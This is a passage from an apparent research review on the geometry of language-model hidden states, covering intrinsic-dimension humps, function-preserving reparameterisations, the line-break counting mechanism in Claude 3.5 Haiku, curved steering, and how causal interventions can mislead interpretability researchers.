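GPT-2's accuracy is close to chance, yet its states end up in about as few dimensions as Mistral's on AG News and in far fewer on COPA. Fewer answer options don't reliably mean fewer dimensions either. In 8 of the 19 models with published figures, the dimension was higher on COPA than on AG News, even though COPA has fewer answer options. COPA has 1,000 questions and AG News 7,600, which may affect the comparison. Across the six Llama models, the rank correlation between final dimension and accuracy ranged from −0.14 to −0.94 depending on the dataset. Joshi and colleagues call final dimension a very weak proxy for how well a model generalises.

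They base their case more on the hump in dimension than on the final dimension, and they report that the hump appears only where accuracy rises well above chance. This is a reasonable argument against the format explanation, since a model that guesses gets the same prompts. But GPT-2 also differs from Llama 3 in many other ways. Comparing questions that one model can answer with questions it can't would be more convincing.

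Their direct reply is that the trend also appears without answer options. They gave Pythia models sums such as "What is 7 plus 12?", which the models could answer with any word in their vocabulary, and again found a hump over the course of training. But the timing differed. In the larger models, accuracy started to rise just after the dimension reached a low point, and the change was more gradual than on multiple-choice questions. If commitment comes at a peak in one task and at a trough in another, we can't use the curve to find the decision unless we already know where the answer becomes readable. The sums are also only partly open-ended, because they all follow one template and have numerical answers.

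Joshi and colleagues say that the evidence is "correlational rather than causal", though they see a weak hint of causation in the order of events. They also acknowledge that the estimators are noisy and that they studied a single output token rather than longer answers.

### The same hump without a question

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found the hump in ordinary text. They took 20-token sequences from books, web pages and Wikipedia, often ending mid-sentence, and measured dimension at the last token in five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. In four of them, the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) confirms the peak in the middle layers on 100-word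 passages.

The answer format therefore can't be the whole cause of the hump, and neither can answering a question, since the model hadn't been asked one. Cheng and colleagues propose that the peak marks the point where the model has extracted the grammar and meaning of the text. Probes for sentence structure and coherence were at or near their best accuracy during the peak, while probes for input length got worse. A model may well have to extract a question's meaning before it can answer it, so both interpretations could be true of the same layers, and we can't distinguish them using the dimension curve alone.

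Shuffled text is a useful control because it keeps the words but destroys the meaning. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each corpus before cutting it into sequences, the dimension stayed low in all layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that low dimension means a settled answer, because the next token in shuffled text is close to unpredictable.

Viswanathan and colleagues ran a similar control and got the opposite result. They took 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each and measured the dimension of all the tokens within one text. Shuffling raised the peak dimension. When they instead compared the last tokens of different 20-token passages, shuffling lowered it, as in the earlier study. They argue that the two calculations describe different surfaces, one reflecting how the tokens within a text relate to each other and the other how whole prompts do.

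Their measurements are also the best evidence for some link between dimension and certainty. Within texts, a higher dimension went with a higher loss, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 in the model OPT-6.7B. A simplified calculation suggests why. If $D$ tokens are candidates at the output and their logits vary independently, the average entropy of the prediction grows roughly as $\ln D$. But this correlation is for averages over a thousand predictions, and it weakens when each prompt contributes only its last token. Earlier studies that used only last tokens found correlations of 0.51 with one estimator and 0.13 with TwoNN for the same model. Cheng and colleagues compared different models and corpora and found a correlation of −0.46, meaning that a higher peak dimension went with better predictions.

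### How the choice of prompts changes the estimate

The number of different final words in two sets of prompts can change which set has the higher dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares 10,000 passages ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions. In Qwen3-8B, the noun set had a much higher dimension in nearly every layer. When each set had only 25 different final words, with 400 passages per word, the preposition set had the higher dimension.

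States with the same final word tend to lie close together, which explains the reversal. The first noun set had more than 2,600 different words, or about four passages per word. GRIDE used 128 neighbours, so most of a state's neighbours had to end in other words, and the estimate described how nouns differ from each other. The 43 prepositions had over 200 passages each, so a state's neighbours could all end in the same word as it did, and the estimate described how one preposition varies with its context. With $N$ passages and $k$ neighbours, the switch between these cases is predicted to begin at $N/k$ different words, here about 78, and this held in all eight models tested.

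The hump in the middle layers appeared in every setting. At the switch, a second peak also appeared in the late layers. Osman and colleagues attribute this peak to a change in the neighbours, not in the model.

Multiple-choice prompts all end in the same token, so the final word can't cause such a switch. The answer letters might cause one, once the states cluster by answer. COPA has about 500 questions per letter, so all 40 neighbours of a state could share its letter. The estimate would then measure how questions with the same answer differ and miss the gap between the answers, which is the part relevant to the decision.

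Results for a single model can also differ widely. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which looks for signs of whether a model's answer is correct, reports that the dimension in Mistral-7B rises from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in the last layers, whereas Joshi and colleagues give final values between 16 and 28 for Mistral. In the first study, the signal of correctness was clearest at layer 23, so information about the answer can be available before the dimension rises. Doimo and colleagues also saw the dimension of Llama 3 8B rise again towards the output when the prompt contained no examples.

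### Is it a dimension at all?

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* raises a more basic objection. A layer that can stretch distances only by a limited factor can't increase the true dimension of the data passing through it. The paper concludes that the rising half of the hump can't be a rise in true dimension.

This argument has a gap when applied to language models. The theorem requires each layer's states to depend only on the states one layer earlier. That is true of all the tokens in a prompt together, but not of the last token alone, because attention brings in information from the others. If every prompt ends in "Answer:", the last token's states start as a single point and spread out as attention adds information from the question, so their dimension can rise without contradicting the theorem.

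The paper's second argument is sound. A model can receive only finitely many prompts, so its hidden states are isolated points, whose dimension is strictly zero at every layer. An estimate of 14 therefore describes how the sampled states are spaced. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, the estimates followed nearly the same curve as matrix entropy. On this account, the fall means that variance has become concentrated in fewer directions, some of which may be unrelated to the answer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy was lowest in the middle layers, but sentences separated best by meaning in later layers, after entropy had started to rise, which is a reason to interpret such concentration cautiously.

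### Telling a decision from its format

A dimension estimate describes a set of prompts, but the model makes a separate decision on each one. If it settles easy questions at layer 15 and hard ones at layer 25, a single curve for all the questions will hide the difference. Researchers could group the questions by the layer where the right letter first becomes readable, with equal numbers in each group, and draw a curve for each group. If the peak or the fall marks the moment of decision, it should come later in the groups whose questions the model settles later. This test needs only the data that Joshi and colleagues collected.

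Researchers could test the effect of the format by keeping the questions and options but telling the model to answer "B" every time. The model would still read the question and print a letter, but it would have nothing to choose. If the dimension fell just as much, the fall would be weak evidence of choosing. The reverse test removes the options and has the model write its answer in full. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this, by collecting hidden states at each of the first 30 tokens of answers to 50 maths problems. This gives 1,500 states, but neighbouring tokens in an answer are closely related, so the sample holds less information than 1,500 independent states would.

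Only an intervention can show whether the fall in dimension is necessary for the decision. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that limit the dimension of particular layers. Researchers could also keep the dimension high by adding random noise to every state after the peak. The noise would have to be about as large as the distance between neighbouring states and avoid the directions that separate the answer letters at the output. If the estimated dimension stayed high and the answers stayed the same, the model could decide without the fall. If the answers changed, researchers would still have to rule out ordinary damage from the noise. They could, for example, add equally large noise along the few directions that already vary most, which should raise the estimate much less.

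## Does a model's function fix its geometry?

Two models can give the same answers to every prompt even though their hidden states have very different geometry. The simplest case involves only the last hidden state $h$ and the unembedding matrix $W$, whose product gives the logits. Replace every $h$ with $Ah$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. Then

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = W(A^{-1}A)h = Wh .$$

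No logit changes on any prompt, but distances and angles between states generally do. The table works this out for two tokens, two prompts and

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| States for the two prompts | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) |
| Rows for the two tokens | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −10) and (0, 10) |
| Logit margin for each prompt | 1 | 1 |
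| Cosine between the states | 0 | 0.995 |
| Distance between the states | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| Distance from each state to the boundary | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Effective rank of a cloud with equal variance in both directions | 2 | 1.02 |

By cosine similarity alone, the two prompts look unrelated before the change and almost identical after it. The same change would make representations with a healthy effective rank appear collapsed.

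Logits, margins and probabilities stay the same under any such change. Identical states stay identical, and distinct states stay distinct. If a linear probe can separate its training examples perfectly, a retrained probe can too, because it can undo $A$. Mahalanobis distance also stays the same, because the covariance matrix changes along with the states. Cosine similarity, straight-line distance, effective rank and participation ratio can change.

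*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a proof that if two models give identical probabilities for every input, their final states can differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof requires the states and the token rows to vary in every dimension.

Their theorem shows that nearly identical probabilities guarantee much less. They construct two models whose states form one cluster per output, but the clusters are arranged in a different order in each model. As the output rows get longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, although no linear map relates their states. In a simulation, making the rows six times as long reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of states, stayed at about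 0.001.

### What normalisation rules out

A standard transformer can't produce every possible $Ah$, because its last normalisation confines the states to an ellipsoid. The matrix in the example would tilt the ellipsoid, and no choice of the learned scaling factors can reproduce that tilt. However, a developer can move the factors into the unembedding matrix without changing any logits. The cosine between two final states therefore depends on whether a researcher measures it before or after the scaling.

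Earlier in the network, the main way to change the representations without changing the output is to rotate them. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that a model with RMSNorm gives the same output if the whole residual stream is rotated and the weights are adjusted to match. Rotation preserves a vector's length, and RMSNorm only divides by a multiple of that length once its learned scale factors have been moved into neighbouring matrices. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains how to rewrite LayerNorm as RMSNorm, so the result also applies to older models that use LayerNorm.

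Rotation leaves distances, cosines and eigenvalues unchanged, but it can alter measurements that depend on individual coordinates. Suppose one of 1,000 coordinates always equals 30, as in the earlier example of inflated cosines. A rotation can spread this constant over all 1,000 coordinates, at about 0.95 each. Deleting one coordinate would then barely change the cosines, but subtracting the mean would still remove the constant.

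If the learned factors stay where they are, even fewer coordinate changes preserve the model's function. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that RMSNorm models then generally allow only reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. LayerNorm models allow reordering and flipping all the signs together. Permitted changes moved the logits of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved its logits by 105.8.

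The growth of vectors with depth is also hard to change without changing the model's output. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes how to do this by rescaling the residual stream by a different amount at each layer, but the method needs a multiplier on the skip connection, which a standard transformer doesn't have.

An attention head allows more freedom, because only the products of queries and keys affect its scores. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix leaves the scores unchanged if every key is multiplied by the inverse of that matrix's transpose. With RoPE, this works only for matrices that are compatible with its rotations. The multiplication can change the cosine between two queries, so that cosine is a less reliable measurement than the cosine between two residual-stream states.

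### The same function with different geometry, and the reverse

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks that multiply an input by one matrix and the result by another. They worked out every pair of matrices that solves a given task as well as possible, and found that the hidden states can take almost any arrangement among these solutions. For a task that involved placing items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that made the hidden states form the shape of an elephant.

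They also altered a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for every training image stayed the same, but its scores could still change, so this alteration preserved less of the network's function than the exact changes above.

A model's function can also change while its hidden states stay fixed, because the second matrix can change on its own. Swapping the rows for "October" and "September" in an unembedding matrix, for example, leaves every prompt's final hidden state the same but makes the model name the wrong month. Function and geometry can therefore each change without the other, which researchers call a double dissociation.

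Braun and colleagues also tested a common way of comparing networks, which uses linear regression to predict one network's hidden states from another's. The result depended mainly on which kind of solution each network used, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

### Three operations on hidden units

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extend the argument to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer:

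$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x + b_j).$$

Each hidden unit computes a feature, and the output weights $a_j$ combine the features. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves $f$ the same for every input. Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of these symmetries affects the hidden states through only three operations and their inverses. The two-unit ReLU network for $|x|$ from an earlier section can illustrate these operations. Its hidden state is (1, 0) for $x=1$ and (0, 1) for $x=-1$.

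- **Addition** introduces units whose contributions to the output are zero or cancel out. A unit that always equals 10 and has an output weight of zero changes the states to (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), raising their cosine from 0 to 0.99.
- **Duplication** replaces a unit with copies that share its output weight. Two copies of the first unit give (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are 1.73 apart instead of 1.41.
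- **Scaling** multiplies a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its output weight by the same number. A factor of ten changes (1, 0) to (10, 0).

To describe the geometry, they use the representational similarity matrix, which lists the inner product of the hidden states for every pair of inputs. If the columns of $H$ are the hidden states, the matrix is

$$H^\top H = \sum_\ell \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top + \sum_k \gamma_k\, u_k u_k^\top .$$

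Each vector $f_\ell$ or $u_k$ lists one feature's values over all the inputs. The first sum is the essential part. For a ReLU network, it comes from units that switch on or off where the function bends, and every network that computes that function must have at least one such unit at each bend. The second sum is the auxiliary part, which comes from units that aren't required to compute the function. Scaling can give the weights $\gamma$ any positive values, so the function doesn't fix even the essential part.

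### A demonstration on four inputs

Theiss and colleagues demonstrate the double dissociation with XOR, a task with four inputs where the answer is "yes" when an input's two signs differ. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLUs each, and 296 reached almost zero loss. These solutions fell into six types in two families. Networks from different families agree on the four inputs but compute different functions. At (0, 0), for example, one family gives a negative score and the other a positive score.

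The table shows hidden states, divided by $\sqrt2$ to give whole numbers, for one network from each family. In the last column, network A has an extra unit copied from network B, with its incoming weights and bias tripled and its output weight set to zero.

| Input | Answer | Network A | Network B | A with the extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | No | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | Yes | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
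| (−1, 1) | Yes | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 3) |
| (1, 1) | No | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1, 6) |

The off-diagonal entries of A's and B's similarity matrices have a correlation of −0.03. Adding the extra unit to A raises the correlation to 0.99, although A still computes exactly the same function. Anyone comparing the matrices would wrongly conclude that the altered A works like B. Comparing A before and after the change would suggest that its function had changed.

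More hidden units allow a wider range of geometries. For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference grows with every added unit until it reaches a limit, which is the same for all functions. If the test inputs are few enough to be affinely independent (at most 785 for images with 784 pixels), the correlation with any reference can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. With $P$ such inputs, $P(P-1)/2-1$ extra units are enough to reach the limit, or 4,949 for 100 inputs. These geometries can all be constructed, but training may produce only a few of them.

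### When the geometry becomes unique

The second half of the paper gives a rule that removes most of this freedom. The rule selects, from all networks of a given width that compute the same function, one with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Weight decay pushes training toward such networks.

For a single ReLU unit, let $r$ be the length of its incoming weights, counting the bias, and $c/r$ the length of its output weights. Scaling changes $r$ but not $c$, which measures how strongly the unit contributes to the function. The sum

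$$r^2 + \frac{c^2}{r^2}$$

is smallest when $r^2 = c$. Since $r^2$ is also the feature's weight in the similarity matrix, a feature that contributes four times as strongly has four times the weight. Auxiliary units only add to the sum, so they disappear. Under this rule, all six types of XOR solution have a unique similarity matrix, and adding more units doesn't change it.

The result has conditions, and Theiss and colleagues give an example where uniqueness fails. The function $\max(0, 1-|x|)$ looks like a tent with bends at −1, 0 and 1. Three ReLUs active to the right of their bends can produce it, and so can three active to the left. Both networks have the same minimum sum of squares, but at $x=2$ all three units are active in the first network and none are active in the second. With six or more units, mixtures of the two give infinitely many geometries.

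Braun and colleagues had found a similar result for linear networks and gave a reason such solutions might be useful. Random noise in the weights does the least damage when the sum of the squared hidden states and squared output weights is as small as possible. In the opening example, the transformation raises the total squared length of the token rows from 2 to 201, so the same small error in a hidden state can change the logits far more. But robustness to input noise and good performance on new examples depend only on the function, so neither favors one geometry.

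The selected geometry also depends on what the rule minimises. In the linear networks, minimising the weights gave a unique similarity matrix, and so did minimising the hidden states together with the output weights, but the two matrices usually differed.

### How far this reaches trained language models

The theorems cover networks without attention, normalisation or skip connections, so they don't apply directly to transformers. But adding units with zero output weight or duplicating units would also leave the output of a transformer's feed-forward block unchanged. These operations change the activations inside the block but not the residual stream. Adding an unused coordinate to the residual stream is harder, because RMSNorm divides by the length of the whole vector. Theiss and colleagues don't claim to have found every way to change a network without changing its function, and there are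 more ways in networks with more layers.

Training may select a geometry even when the function doesn't determine it. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyses deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small samples of data. SGD implicitly favours solutions with small gradients. In the paper's model, this gives all the networks the same hidden geometry up to rotation and overall scale, even if they have different depths or receive linearly transformed versions of the data. Most solutions with the same loss lack this shared geometry.

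Weight decay breaks the agreement in Ziyin and Chuang's model. This is consistent with the results on minimum norms, which concern uniqueness for one function or dataset. They compare networks that receive different versions of the data, and the minimum-norm geometry depends on the version. Ziyin and Chuang also leave open how far their result extends to other training algorithms, and developers usually train language models with Adam rather than plain SGD.

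Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Theiss and colleagues cite Wolfram and Schein (2025), who found that layers at similar depths produce similar activations in different language models. Ziyin and Chuang, however, cite a typical CKA score of about 0.2 for real models. CKA compares two similarity matrices and equals 1 when they match up to scale. Shkolnikov (2026) tested how accurately linear probes could read finger-joint angles from image encoders. Two encoders gave almost equal accuracy but had a CKA score of only 0.41, and across 28 pairs, CKA had no detectable relation to the difference in accuracy. Equal accuracy on five angles is a much weaker condition than computing the same function, so this is limited evidence that models with the same function can differ in geometry.

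Similar geometry in separately trained models wouldn't prove that the function fixes it either. Developers train these models on similar text with similar methods, and those methods might favour the same solution. Sweeney compared individual coordinates and found that models fine-tuned from the same base largely kept them, while separate pretraining runs had stable matches for only 0.5 to 3.1 percent. These comparisons can't show whether the function fixes the geometry, because a rotation could change every coordinate without changing any distances.

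Theiss and colleagues prove that extra width allows more variety in a network's geometry. Yet when Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers from twenty random starts at each of several widths, the wider networks had more similar final states. Training therefore seems to use only part of the variety that width allows. However, Nielsen and colleagues used a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps, so it would miss the kind of change in the opening example.

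A better test would be to train several copies of a language model on the same text from different random starts, then compare their hidden states on the same new prompts. For each pair of copies, researchers could fit the best rotation with a common scale and the best invertible linear map, then check both on further prompts. If the rotation fit about as well as the linear map, training would have removed most of the freedom that changes cosines and effective rank. If the linear map fit much better, much of that freedom would remain. Kulkarni and colleagues found that small models with almost the same loss can differ widely in effective rank, which suggests that researchers should also vary the training settings.

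The copies would still differ somewhat in function, which could explain some of the mismatch. To avoid this, researchers could take one trained model and alter it in a way that exactly preserves its function, such as multiplying some feed-forward units by ten and dividing their output weights by ten. They could then continue training the original and the altered model on the same text, with and without weight decay. If the altered geometry moved back towards the original only with weight decay, that would be direct evidence that weight decay selects the original geometry. If it stayed different in both runs while the predictions remained the same, the geometry would depend on where training started, and comparing ranks or cosines inside the blocks of two models would reveal little about how their computations differ.

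## Can interventions tie geometry to behaviour?

If a model could produce the same output with a different geometry, measuring the geometry isn't enough to explain that output. Researchers also have to find the part of the model that uses the geometry and show that changing the geometry changes the output as predicted. In the most complete example, Gurnee and colleagues traced one line-break decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the input tokens to the boundary between two answers.

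### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides to end a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width. A model that continues such text has to predict when a newline character will end the line. Tokens aren't labelled with their length, so the model has to estimate how many characters the line already has, how wide the document's lines are, and how long the next word will be. The team wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku usually broke lines in the right places. In their main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit and Haiku predicts a newline.

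Five attention heads in the first layer compute most of the initial character count. Each head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads switch at different distances from the newline. Each head's output combines an estimate of about four characters per token with a correction for long or short tokens. The individual outputs each lie close to a straight line, but their sum follows a curve. These five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

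The curve keeps 150 counts apart without the very long vectors that some counts would need on a straight line. Normalisation would remove most of that length. The next step also requires a matrix that shifts every count along the curve, which a rotation can do if the curve has a suitable shape.

The newline tokens hold the line width on a similar curve. "Boundary heads" rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. As a simplified example, suppose both curves are circles with two degrees per character, and the head turns the count by a further ten degrees. For a count $c$ and a width $k$, the match between the two vectors is

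$$\cos\bigl(2^\circ\,(c+5-k)\bigr).$$

With a width of 50, the match is best at a count of 45, so the head attends most strongly to the newline when five characters remain. The match is as good at 40 as at 50, so this head can't distinguish ten remaining characters from none, but a second head with a different rotation can. Haiku has sets of about three such heads, and their summed output follows a curve that lies mostly in two dimensions and spaces the possible numbers of remaining characters evenly.

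Late in the network, the remaining space $r$ and the length $l$ of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If we treat each as a straight axis, with perpendicular unit vectors $a$ and $b$, the state is $h = ra + lb$ and

$$(b-a)\cdot h = l-r .$$

In the "aluminum" example, this is 10 − 8 = 2. A positive value means the word doesn't fit, so the hyperplane where the value is zero separates "break the line" from "continue". The team drew such a plane from average states and applied it to real text, where it distinguished newlines from other tokens with a score of 0.91 (0.5 is chance). Some errors come from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

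### Changing the count

To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues first set the six dimensions of the counting curve to zero in one early layer. The loss rose greatly only where the next token was a newline. They then replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average state at count $c$, the new state is

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

Making this change only within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Replacing the estimate of remaining characters had the same effect. So the network doesn't ignore this curve, unlike the one in the sceptics' example. However, these interventions didn't alter the length of the next word, so there is less causal evidence for the final hyperplane than for the two steps before it.

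Another test changed only the prompt. Some counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list code changes. When the team inserted "@@" into the prompt without changing the line's length, those heads attended to it and the model failed to predict the newline. The team tried 180 two-character strings in all. The newline's probability was originally 79 percent, and most strings lowered it only moderately. The strings that lowered it most tended to draw the heads' attention away from the newline. This is strong evidence because the team predicted the error from the mechanism, and the model computed all the hidden states itself.

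The explanation took a lot of manual work. The team started with probes and with patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, and made little progress. They didn't know to separate the line width from the character count, or that the width was stored only at newlines. They then used a dictionary of 10 million sparse features and traced which ones influenced a newline prediction. Dozens looked vaguely related to newlines, and their roles became clear only in tests on synthetic text. The team still hasn't explained how Haiku infers the width from several earlier lines or handles words made of several tokens.

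### When the curve starts to matter

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, 2026) followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at one fixed width. Early in training, removing the counting subspace had no effect. As the curve formed, removing the subspace increasingly raised the loss and suppressed newline predictions. The curve emerged fairly suddenly, at the same time as accurate line breaks. During this transition, the weights showed signs of leaving a saddle point, where the loss is flat but can still fall in some direction.

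The lack of an early effect is partly inevitable, since a model that can't yet predict line breaks can't lose that ability. Still, it shows that the removal wasn't harmful at every stage of training. The fixed width also makes the model's task easier than Haiku's, because the model can learn one limit instead of comparing the count with a width inferred from the text.

Todd and colleagues found a similar helical curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three dimensions sharply increased line-break errors, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. As in their work on months, they trained the model only to improve the geometry and compared this with ordinary training on correct newlines.

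| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary training | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Training on the helix only | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Original with a trained model's helix copied in | 12.9 | – |

The model needs the helix, but an imprecise helix seems to cause little of its error. Ordinary training reduced the error most while barely changing the helix, and copying in the helix from either trained model hardly helped. Copying a low-dimensional subspace, or states from later layers, recovered much of the gain from helix training. That gain therefore came largely from changes other than those to the helix, as it had with the months.

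### Steering along a curve

Removing a subspace destroys the information in it along with the shape of the representations, so it can't show whether the shape itself affects behaviour. Steering moves a hidden state towards a chosen target, so researchers can use it to compare a curved path with a straight one.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random whole numbers from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be compared directly with the distribution. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the distribution. The model's states for distributions with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, formed a curve.

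The team then tried to move the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Steering in a straight line towards the average state for 700 made the spread much too large, while steering along a smooth curve through the average states kept it near 100. They also steered along the directions of linear probes for the mean. Using a single probe direction again changed the spread. Using a sequence of directions that varied with the mean preserved it, but only between about 300 and 500.

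The curvature alone doesn't explain why the straight path failed. Logits depend linearly on the state that enters the unembedding matrix, so a state halfway between two others receives the average of their logits. For exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, this average is

$$-\frac{(x-300)^2+(x-700)^2}{4\cdot 100^2} = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot 100^2}-2 .$$

This describes a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and an unchanged standard deviation of 100. Sarfati and colleagues describe steering states from the last layer, where only normalisation comes before the unembedding matrix. If the two states have equal lengths, rescaling their midpoint to that length would narrow the distribution. The extra spread therefore probably comes from the tails, where the model's probabilities need not follow a normal curve. Whether a straight path works depends on both the readout and the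 shape of the states.

Another researcher independently repeated the study and found the same difference between straight and curved steering, but some of the geometric measurements replicated less well. The original study reported that probes for intermediate means could be constructed accurately from neighbouring probes. The researcher found a much poorer match, even with the released code. A reported drop in the probes' dimensionality at the last layer disappeared when the probes were fitted with a different algorithm.

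Wurgaft and colleagues measured the benefit of curved steering on four tasks in Llama 3.1 8B by adding up how far the output probabilities differed from natural ones along each path. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with a natural sequence of outputs and searching for hidden states that would produce it. The last two columns show how closely these states, and those on a straight line, followed the original curve.

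| Task | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path | Reverse search ($R^2$) | Straight line ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The first comparison favours the curve because the curve passes through the average states for all the intermediate answers, which should give fairly natural outputs. A path of straight segments through the same averages would show whether the smooth shape adds anything. The reverse search is better evidence because it starts from the outputs, although it was limited to 32 main directions of the hidden states. The benefit also depends on how strongly the states curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, on artificial data, a nonlinear method's advantage over straight-line steering grew as curvature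 increased.

### Wider margins without a better model

Steering tests whether a structure controls a particular answer. Brett instead tried to improve a general measure, the logit margin, by training Qwen3.5 4B for 200 steps on Wikipedia text. The training added a reward for separating the leading tokens to the usual next-token loss. One version rewarded the margin directly. A gentler version used the Fisher metric to separate the five leading tokens. This metric measures how much a small change in the hidden state alters the output probabilities.

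At a strength of 0.6, the gentler version raised the median margin by 28 percent, from 1.030 to 1.317, and left the average score on six benchmarks unchanged at 63.2 percent. Accuracy on the Wikipedia text rose from 47.1 to 51.4 percent, but 84 percent of the net gain came from tokens that occur at least 100 times in that text. By Brett's figures, these tokens account for about 57 percent of positions. Punctuation, spaces and symbols contributed 66 percent of the gain.

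Brett measured the margins and this accuracy on the same text used for training. The results therefore show that training can widen margins at chosen positions, but not that the wider margins carry over to new text. Brett also did no run with the margin term switched off, arguing that comparing different strengths serves the same purpose. For the margins, it partly does. The median margin was 1.174 at a strength of 0.15, 1.220 at 0.3 and 1.317 at 0.6. Extending this trend to zero gives about 1.13, so ordinary training may account for a third of the increase.

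The accuracy gain is harder to attribute to the margin term. Raising the term's strength from 0.15 to 0.6 increased the number of corrected predictions only from 16,195 to 16,327. Brett interprets this as a limit on how many errors better geometry can fix, but ordinary training on the test text would produce the same pattern.

Rewarding the margin directly at a strength of 1.0 gave a median margin of 1.932, but 39,108 correct predictions became wrong and only 16,719 wrong ones became correct. Accuracy fell to about 38 percent. Simply doubling every row of the unembedding matrix would double every margin without changing any top token. A higher median margin therefore doesn't mean the model is better. As with methods that raise rank, researchers need to check what else the training changed.

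### What a successful intervention can hide

Interventions can create hidden states that the model never produces on its own. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1, and a researcher copies the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that exhaustive copying of this kind produces states outside the natural region for almost any shape of region. They also found that three common intervention methods produce unnatural states. Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use.

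A common safeguard is to check that altered states stay close to natural ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the altered states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. Similar shifts at a neighbouring token had much less effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result.

However, an intervention that produces a state close to natural ones can still work through the wrong pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then ran 1.4 million interventions and identified those that gave the expected answer only because of a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", using distance to the nearest natural state to detect these cases gave scores of 0.21 to 0.46, below the chance level of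 0.5, because the misleading interventions tended to produce states closer to natural ones than the valid interventions did.

An alternative test restricts later units to the values they take in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the test flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30 percent of successful interventions on a grammar task when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information.

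The risk is greatest when researchers optimise an intervention to produce a chosen answer. On the "he" or "she" task, 81 to 100 percent of successful optimised interventions depended mainly on planted pathways that pushed units outside their normal range. The reverse search by Wurgaft and colleagues is more exposed to this risk than the line-break interventions, which use average states rather than states optimised for the output. A failed intervention can also mislead, for example if the altered state stays within a stable region.

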